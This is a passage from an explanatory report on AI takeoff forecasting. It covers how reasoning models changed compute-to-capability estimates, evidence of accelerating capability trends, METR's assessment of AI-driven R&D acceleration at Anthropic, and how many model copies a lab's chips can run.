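To convert these gains into compute, a modeller needs to know how much capability an OOM of compute used to add. The best evidence comes from families of models that one company trained by the same recipe at different sizes, because better algorithms can't explain the differences within a family. Meta trained the models in each Llama generation on about the same amount of text, so training compute within a generation rises in proportion to the number of parameters. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models form a similar family, but both are reasoning models.

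| Family | Ratio of training compute | Gain in ECI | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters | 51× | 13.6 | 8 |
| gpt-oss, 20b to 120b | about 9× | 3.9 | 4 |

If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 8 to 15 points, the typical gain of about 6 points is equivalent to using 2.5 to 6 times as much pretraining compute. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is equivalent to using 8 to 50 times as much. Epoch's central estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning fits o1 but looks high for the later pairs, possibly because companies had started using some of the same post-training techniques on their ordinary models. Under the old mapping, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 would have taken 6 to 35 times as much compute.

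The gap may have grown again in 2026. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, apparently a faster variant, scores 143.6. This 15-point difference is larger than any in the table, but the comparison holds only if the two models share a pretrained base, which outsiders can't confirm.

### A higher curve or a steeper one

The reasoning pairs show that the curve of capability against training compute has moved up, but not whether it has become steeper. Both models in a pair have nearly the same training compute, so each pair gives one point on the old curve and one directly above it.

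*Takeoff speeds update*, an early 2025 LessWrong post that reruns the Full Takeoff Model with newer data, describes a steeper curve, in which effective compute would behave more like compute raised to a power that depends on algorithms than like the product of compute and software efficiency. Better algorithms would then make each further order of magnitude of compute more valuable.

The direct way to check would be to regress scores on training compute separately for models from before and after late 2024, but good data for that are scarce. In a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch team member noted that compute estimates are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

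The only slope here for reasoning models comes from the gpt-oss pair. It is 4 points per OOM, lower than either Llama figure, but the evidence is weak. The 90% interval for the smaller model spans 12 points. The last step in the Llama 3.1 family, from 70 to 405 billion parameters, added less than 5 points per OOM, so the curve may already have been flattening before reasoning models. OpenAI might also have trained both models on a stronger model's outputs, which would make the gap between their scores smaller than their own compute would produce.

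MIRI's regressions also test whether better software only shifted the curve. If it did, the compute needed to reach a given capability level would fall at the same rate at every level. MIRI found that it fell 17- to 26-fold a year at three levels of its index, but more than 3,000-fold at another. The average was 44-fold after leaving out the data points that a commenter had questioned. Differences this large between levels probably reflect a shortage of models at some levels more than any real change in slope.

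Shen and colleagues' chess experiments are the best reason to expect a steeper compute-to-capability curve, since RL compute improved models more when they had more pretraining. If the same holds at the frontier, the slope should rise when labs scale up pretraining and RL together. But repeated upward shifts of the curve explain the existing data about as well, because labs improved their training recipes several times while the compute behind their best models grew slowly.

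### Gains that depend on the task

The size of the apparent shift depends heavily on the test. With its longest chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than its likely base model, a gain that would take about 100 times the training compute on Denain's trend. Its 7.5-point gain on the ECI, which averages over many benchmarks, corresponds to only 3 to 9 times the compute.

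General scores can also miss the skill that matters most to a lab. GPT-4.5 scores about 3 points higher on the ECI than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding and saw this as a disaster. If he is right, training compute predicted the models' overall ranking but not their ranking at coding.

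Takeoff depends on whether progress on work that is easy to check, such as speeding up code, carries over to work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a research direction, because AI research includes both. The AI Futures Project models research taste, the ability to choose directions and learn from experiments, separately from coding, so its model can represent a system that codes very well but has poor research taste. However, both abilities rise with a single effective-compute figure, so a modeller who calibrates that figure on coding has to guess how much of the progress carries over to taste.

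GATE is less able to represent this. It ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest, and in the model, an AI that can do one task can do every easier one. One limitation Epoch lists is that GATE reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension.

### What this does to the thresholds

This example assumes that a lab has reached 10²⁷ effective FLOP, adds one order of magnitude a year, and gets no research help from AI. The table gives Davidson's two thresholds in effective compute as modellers counted it before reasoning models, so any gain from reasoning appears as a lower threshold.

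| Change to the mapping | 20% automation | Full automation | Years until 20% | Years from 20% to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10³² | 10³⁶ | 5 | 4 |
| Tenfold gain on every task | 10³¹ | 10³⁵ | 4 | 4 |
| Each OOM adds twice as much | 10²⁹·⁵ | 10³¹·⁵ | 2.5 | 2 |
| Each OOM adds half as much | 10³⁷ | 10⁴⁵ | 10 | 8 |
| Tenfold gain on half of all tasks | 10³¹·⁵ | 10³⁶ | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An upward shift brings takeoff a year closer without changing its length. A change in slope affects both when takeoff happens and how long it lasts, and matters by far the most of the three. The last row assumes that checkable tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels and that each OOM automates another 20% of tasks, including below the first threshold. Takeoff then starts half a year earlier but ends at the same time, because the tasks that RL doesn't help still need 10³⁶.

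An upward shift has a different effect in GATE. The model sets the gap between the first newly automated tasks and full automation at 55% of the distance, in OOMs, from the largest run at the start to the full-automation threshold. Entering a tenfold gain as a larger starting run therefore narrows the gap from 5.9 OOMs to 5.4 and slightly shortens takeoff itself.

GATE also counts some of the gain already. It calculates the capability of a system as:

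capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

By default m is 2, so 100 times the inference compute is equivalent to ten times the training compute. The inference multiplier can reach 100,000, which makes maximum thinking equivalent to 2.5 OOMs of training compute. A modeller who also adds a tenfold gain from reasoning to the training run would double-count the part of that gain due to longer thinking.

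### Rerunning the Full Takeoff Model

*Takeoff speeds update* made two changes to Davidson's model. The first was to update the growth rate of effective compute, which the original settings put at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's data showed physical compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, for a combined rate of about 12-fold. That change alone moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

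The other change replaced the brain-based threshold with one based on what AI could already do. The post's guess is that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and it puts their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. Davidson's estimates imply that going from 1% to 20% automation takes 2 OOMs of effective compute, and reaching 100% takes 4 more. Starting from 2.5%, about 5.4 OOMs remain, so full automation takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This change alone moves the predicted date of full automation to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028.

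That threshold is below GATE's range, and adjusting for GATE's later base year would lower it further. It also depends on a guess about the starting share in 2024. The same calculation gives 10³³ FLOP for a share of 1% and about 3 × 10³¹ for a share of 10%. At 12-fold annual growth, those two thresholds would be reached about a year and a half apart, so the guess affects the date less than it affects the threshold.

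The size of the gap matters more. In the post's conservative scenario, current AI can automate 1% of research tasks, the gap from 1% to full automation is 8 orders of magnitude instead of 6, and progress slows sharply, so full automation comes in 2036. In the aggressive scenario, current AI can automate 10% of research tasks, the gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude, and progress doesn't slow, so full automation comes by the end of 2026. The post's overall estimate is about 2030, which is within the range of the late 2020s to early 2030s that the AI Futures Project gives for the updated model.

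Most of that change does not depend on reasoning models. The growth rates come from pretraining data, and the post estimates o1's effective compute from its API price, which it uses as a proxy for size. This puts o1's effective compute at only about twice that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But o1 scores at least 8 ECI points more than either version of Sonnet, a gap that corresponds to 4 to 11 times the compute under the old mapping. Placing o1 higher would raise the threshold by the same factor and would not change the date, as long as growth stayed the same. The post acknowledges that growth might change. If RL had raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, the post's aggressive scenario would be the closest to reality.

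This uncertainty shifts the AI Futures Project's forecast by about four years under Kokotajlo's settings. With those settings, its model gives an Automated Coder in 2034 if time horizons grow exponentially at their long-run rate, and in 2030 if they double every four months, as they have in the RL era.

### Why pretraining might still transfer

GPT-4.5 is the strongest evidence that the old mapping still holds. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models to a run with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. Meta released those models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so algorithms had little time to improve between them. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 is about 2 points above the line Epoch fitted to ordinary models. It disappointed people because RL on smaller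 models had become a much cheaper way to improve performance.

GPT-4.5's size also raised its price. OpenAI charged $75 for a million input tokens and $150 for a million output tokens, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. Epoch doubts that price was the deciding factor, since OpenAI could have trained a smaller model on the larger one's outputs.

Larger pretrained models still make better starting points for RL, as the experiments with math and chess models showed. A lab that can no longer scale RL cheaply therefore has good reason to return to larger pretraining runs. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that shortages of high-quality text or RL environments could prevent this, and that the return to the old growth rate might be brief.

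By 2026 the hardware for larger runs was arriving. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures don't show that pretraining runs have grown, because labs also use their chips for experiments, RL and customers. Cursor's move to training a larger model from scratch is more specific evidence, but Cursor had been building on others' pretrained models.

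Such runs could show whether the compute-to-capability curve has shifted upward or become steeper. If a lab pretrains with ten times the compute and scales its RL to match, the Llama slopes predict a gain of 8 to 15 ECI points, before counting any improvement in algorithms. A gain closer to gpt-oss's 4 points would mean the old thresholds are too low, and a gain of 20 or more would mean they are too high.

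## How fast capabilities have grown since reasoning models appeared

Forecasters know more about how capabilities have grown over time than about how they have grown with training compute, because companies announce release dates but mostly keep compute secret. Progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The speedup might last, fade once RL compute can no longer grow so quickly, or keep increasing.

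These possibilities lead to very different takeoffs. In the AI Futures Model, one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute counts as 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so Davidson's four-OOM gap between 20% and full automation is 60 points. If the ECI rises at a constant rate, crossing that gap takes ten years at 6 points a year, a little over four years at 14, and about two years at 28.

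### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speedup on four measures of capability. The first is the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a constant pace. Epoch built the other two for the study. One is a mathematics index that combines competition problems with FrontierMath, using the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI but applying it to individual questions. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code and get only five attempts, with no outside tools.

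Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score (or the logarithm of the time horizon), t is the years since the first data point, and the other values come from the fit.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
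| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant progress with at most one change |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The yearly gain rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | The yearly gain grows by a constant percentage |
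| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

More flexible curves tend to fit past data better, so Epoch compared how well each curve predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and checked their predictions against the models that followed. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this through the rest of the data. It mainly measured the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch chose that period in advance, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data to test the forecast.

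Release schedules can distort a test like this, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch therefore ran it on four versions of the data: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two daily series that filled the gaps between records in different ways. It also removed single data points, or blocks of 10% of the days, to see whether a different curve would then fit best. Epoch describes this last step as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

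Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusion held in all four versions of the data. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish a growth rate, and six months is too short to distinguish the curves. If the ECI were rising by 14 points a year, and that rate itself increased by 5 points every year, the accelerating curve would be only 0.6 points above the straight line after six months. That is much less than the uncertainty in one model's score, which is usually two or three points either way. After two years the difference would be 10 points. Curves that are barely distinguishable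 in Epoch's test would therefore give very different forecasts for a takeoff lasting several years.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for a kind of model that companies hadn't released yet. The split's success is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but weaker evidence that the new line will stay straight.

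Epoch cautions that the cause of the acceleration is hard to isolate, because within a few months labs scaled up inference compute, used more RL after pretraining, and trained models to produce reasoning tokens. The three measures that accelerated mainly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs have concentrated their efforts. WeirdML's restrictive setup has not been a focus of RL training, which may be why progress there continued at its old pace. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. If the focus of RL is the reason, progress on the parts of AI research that are hard to grade may also be closer to the old pace.

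### Points per year and doubling times

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In December 2024, o1 was 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model, which is more than a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

The 6-point figure may understate what labs could have achieved without reasoning, because they moved much of their effort to reasoning models. The last non-reasoning model to set a record was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. Epoch also divided all models by date and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. That speedup came five months before the first reasoning model, though so few models set records in 2024 that the exact month is uncertain.

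In January, METR (2026) published new time-horizon estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, based on more tasks and new testing software. The estimated growth depends on where the trend starts.

| Start of trend | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Individual models show the same pattern. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could do tasks that take a human programmer 4 minutes, o1 could do 40-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. The length of tasks that models could do therefore doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

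In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so it lengthens the doubling time by only days. A bigger limitation is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May, it could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from a new and more capable Anthropic model family, was at least 16 hours.

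In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Daniel Kokotajlo described other weaknesses in METR's horizon measurements. The people who set the human times for the longer tasks seemed to be more skilled than those who timed the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits its curve, a model that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

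### Why growth sped up, and what should happen next

If reasoning models gave labs a better way to turn new compute and ideas into capability, the steeper trend of about 14 ECI points a year should last, as labs keep finding better RL recipes and harder training tasks.

If the extra growth came from scaling RL up from a tiny share of training compute, it should fade once RL takes up most of that compute. Labs would keep the gains they had made, but progress would fall back towards the older rate.

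If the growth comes from AI speeding up AI research, it should keep accelerating, because each better model would help produce the next one sooner. The AI Futures Project also expects time horizons to start doubling faster at some point, even if AI does not speed up research.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned against the view that the recent speedup was the start of those shorter doublings. The speedup had also appeared on other benchmarks, where the theory of shorter doublings doesn't apply, and he saw a simpler explanation in RL, which companies had begun scaling up heavily in 2024 at a pace they would not be able to sustain. He expected growth to return towards its long-run average "starting about now", or whenever RL became the majority of training compute. He thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not, and called continuing acceleration "plausible (though not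 likely)".

He also said he would expect full automation of coding sooner if benchmark trends kept their current pace or sped up, or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026.

Toby Ord, whose estimates of RL's returns were the most pessimistic, expected the slowdown later. In 2026 he thought labs could still scale RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then another tenfold, because they had already afforded a training run that large with GPT-4.5. He expected progress to slow a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027, with further scaling of compute contributing perhaps half as much as before.

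Ord's timing is consistent with a calculation of how long the one-time boost would last. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, his two tenfold steps would take about 20 months, so a lab that started in early 2026 would run out of this extra growth in late 2027.

He also warned that benchmarks might not show the slowdown. A company can keep raising scores by letting models use more inference, and METR's time horizons do not account for the cost of that inference. RL mainly improves skills that are easy to grade and that companies care about, which are often the skills that benchmarks test.

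### The slowdown forecasts against the 2026 data

The public data for the first half of 2026 show no return to the old rate. In Epoch's table of ECI scores, the record rose from 136.6 (o1-mini, September 2024) to 150.0 (GPT-5, August 2025) and then to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026), a rate of just under 15 points a year in both periods.

The most relevant period is the six months after Kokotajlo's forecast, from December 2025 to June 2026. The record rose by 7.4 points, when a return to 8 points a year would have given 4, but the scores are uncertain enough that this difference isn't decisive. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored about a point below the record. That isn't much evidence of a slowdown, because more than three months passed before a model beat o1.

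Time horizons also stayed on the faster trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend line at a 50% success rate, and on it or slightly below at 80%. Todd estimated from Mythos's benchmark scores that its 50% horizon would be about 40 hours, longer than METR's longest task. He expected an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, which would be six months of progress in two months.

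Within three months of his forecast, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his co-author Eli Lifland chose 4.5. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. On the revenue test, Anthropic had also stayed on trend, with annualized revenue still growing tenfold a year and now above $10 billion.

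The slowdown did not start when Kokotajlo first thought it might, but this doesn't settle whether RL explains the speedup. He had tied his forecast to RL taking up most of training compute, and outsiders don't know when that happened at the largest labs. If OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that point in mid-2025, as xAI's chart suggests xAI did, growth should have slowed by early 2026. Either they still had room to scale RL, as Ord thought, or something else took over as RL's extra growth ran out, such as better RL recipes, larger pretraining runs or help from AI itself.

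Ord's main forecast is about 2027 and later, so these data can't test it. The ECI doesn't show the slight slowing he expected for 2026, but his argument implies that it might not.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores leave out unreleased models, which might be the first to show AI speeding up its own development. METR studied such models at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

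The central measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data include three unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They matter a great deal to the result because, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the public models alone could support the view that scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the same rate as before.

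METR's broader judgment is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9 figure, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

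Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put AI's contribution at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and moved their forecasts much earlier as a result. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of progress speeding up that much by November 2026.

METR says it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It has weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup. Employees told METR that research was speeding up mainly through AI assistance, and that AI did little of the research fully autonomously. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little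 effort and because a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR also looked for obstacles to further acceleration and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

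### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster.

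METR had seen internal data on pretraining, RL and training compute, as well as the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

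An earlier episode shows how much outside access can matter. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

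### How robust the doubling is

METR's estimate of the speedup depends on which models it counts and how it draws the trend. Its alternative analyses give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. When it includes models from all developers, the speedup falls to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

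dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart on LessWrong and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. Public ECI scores can provide a rougher check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's scores rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Fable 5 they rose by about 22 points a year, but ending the period six weeks later with Opus 5 lowers this to 18.

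| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Anthropic, technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7× |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63× |
| Public ECI scores, up to Fable 5 | 1.7× |
| Public ECI scores, up to Opus 5 | 1.4× |
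| METR's overall judgment | about 2× (1.3× to 3×) |

All of these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a doubling is near the top of what the simpler checks show. The estimates also all rely on indices that lean towards tasks a computer can check. METR lists this as one reason its estimate might be too high; another is that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before the speedup. The estimate might be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if AI takes over more research tasks. METR adds that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

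### AI assistance or a late RL boost

Anthropic's slow start suggests another explanation for its speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by arguing that Anthropic's speedup might be the same one OpenAI had gone through a year earlier. The overall ECI trend steepened in 2024 mostly because OpenAI's models started improving faster. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor of about two, but not until late 2025, so each lab has sped up once. People attributed OpenAI's speedup to large-scale RL, since coding agents were still too weak to help much, and nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

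METR's finding about compute may not rule this out. If RL starts as a small share of training compute, it can grow 100-fold while the total only doubles, so the total could have grown at its usual pace throughout an RL scale-up. METR saw separate figures for RL and took non-AI causes into account, so it may have had good reasons to reject this explanation for most of the current speedup, but outsiders can't tell because of the redactions.

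The later models are some evidence against a late RL boost. Public scores alone could reflect a single jump, but the unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after it. However, OpenAI's progress also stayed on a steeper line for well over a year after its speedup, so a few months of data from Anthropic can't distinguish a boost from RL from a boost from AI assistance. An RL boost should fade as Anthropic's RL compute catches up with its pretraining compute, while a boost from AI assistance should grow as the assistants improve, unless a shortage of experiment compute or ideas limits progress. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which could help settle the question if it includes how much RL compute each model used.

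## How many copies of a reasoning model can run at once

If AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's speedup, as METR believes, how far the speedup can go depends partly on how much AI labor a lab's chips can supply. The older takeoff models estimated this supply by dividing the compute freed at the end of a training run by the compute one copy needs, as in the first worked example.

The approximations used earlier were 6ND FLOP to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, and 2N FLOP to write one token. If training lasts T seconds and each copy writes s tokens per second, then:

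copies = (6ND / T) ÷ (2N × s) = 3D / (T × s)

The number of copies that the training chips can run doesn't depend on model size, because a model with twice the parameters needs twice the chips both for training and for each copy. The chips used to train a model on ten trillion tokens in 10⁷ seconds can then run 300,000 copies, each writing 10 tokens per second.

If the lab also uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and still finishes in 10⁷ seconds, it needs twice as many chips and can then run 600,000 copies. By this rule, the move to reasoning models increases the number of AI workers, but the rule doesn't account for how long each copy takes to finish a task.

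### From copies to finished tasks

The general formula works for any stock of chips, whether or not they trained the model:

copies = inference capacity ÷ (compute per token × tokens per second per copy)

Inference capacity is the FLOP per second that a lab can use for running models, after allowing for the time its chips spend waiting. The number of copies is a fair guide to the work done if every task takes about the same number of tokens. Reasoning models use very different amounts. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agentic coding, where the model plans, uses tools and checks its own results, took 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. A modeller therefore also needs a formula for output:

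tasks per day = inference capacity × 86,400 ÷ (compute per token × tokens per task)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Tokens per second don't appear, because making each copy twice as fast halves the number of copies and leaves the daily total unchanged.

Suppose a lab has 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for automated research, and each copy of its model uses 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and writes 50 tokens per second. Each task would take a skilled person an hour, and a person does eight a day.

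| Stage | FLOP per token | Tokens per task | Copies | Tasks per day | Equivalent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 × 10¹¹ | 100,000 | 400,000 | 17 million | 2.2 million |
| Model thinks ten times as long | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1 million | 400,000 | 1.7 million | 220,000 |
| Compute per token then falls tenfold | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 million | 4 million | 17 million | 2.2 million |

Longer thinking cuts the lab's daily output by 90% without changing the number of copies. When each token later takes less compute, the number of copies rises tenfold, but output only returns to its original level. The lab still gains if longer thinking lets the model do tasks it used to fail. It could also have recovered its output by training the model to reach the same answers in a tenth of the tokens, which would have kept the number of copies at 400,000.

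### The 2025 estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. Epoch assumed the inference chips ran at 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which would let OpenAI produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

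An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for use through OpenAI's API brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch's median from the two methods was 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the daily token total by that figure gives 80 million workers. But on METR tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, while a person thinks through about 30,000 in that time. Adjusting for GPT-5's higher token use gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the approaches and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

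Some older estimates divided a lab's compute by the computing power of a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That method yields about 100,000 workers for OpenAI, 70 times fewer than Epoch's median. (Epoch's article gives the ratio as 500, which doesn't match its own figures.) Running GPT-5 at a person's thinking speed would take about 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, hundreds of times less than the brain figure. So a token-based count can be well above the older one, even with long chains of thought.

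OpenAI's 7 million digital workers can do only tasks that GPT-5 can do, and most of the chips needed to run them were busy serving customers. But even 1% of them would be seven times the combined staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch puts at around 10,000, and could work on whatever parts of AI research they could handle. A lab that assigns more chips to them has fewer left for experiments.

### Why memory matters as well as FLOP

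The formulas above count only arithmetic. When a model generates text, its chips also move data from memory to the processors, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The rate at which they can move it is called memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from Moonshot. The chips handle a request in two stages. In prefill, they process the whole prompt at once, so they load the model's parameters once and then do a great deal of arithmetic. In decoding, they generate one token at a time, and for each token they have to load the parameters again and read the KV cache, a stored record of every earlier token in the conversation. Prefill is therefore mostly limited by FLOP, and decoding by bandwidth.

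Kimi's parameters take up 500 GB at the precision Epoch assumes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 TB per second, so it can load the parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds. With a single user, the rack would have to load them again for each token, which limits it to about 1,150 tokens per second. Its processors would sit idle most of the time. Operators avoid this by serving hundreds of users together, since they can all share one load of the parameters.

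However, users can't share the cache, and each user's takes about 280 MB for a context of 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 GB for 128,000. In tests, chips reach only about 30% of their rated bandwidth. If memory reads were the only limit and each copy wrote 35 tokens per second, a rack could run about 16,000 copies with the shorter context but only about 1,000 with the longer one.

Long reasoning takes more computing resources partly because the model rereads its chain of thought from the cache for every new token. When the prompt is short, a chain ten times as long needs about 100 times as much reading from the cache.

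Engineers have found ways to use the idle hardware. While the processors wait on memory during decoding, they can start the prefill for other users' requests. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This triples decoding speed when bandwidth is the limit, and raises overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Epoch tested its calculation against 111 runs from a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Before correction, the calculation overestimated real speeds by a factor of five on average. After correcting for this, Epoch estimated how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could write at the end of 2025. The last column shows that estimate divided by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch takes as the slowest speed users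 will accept.

| Context per request | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
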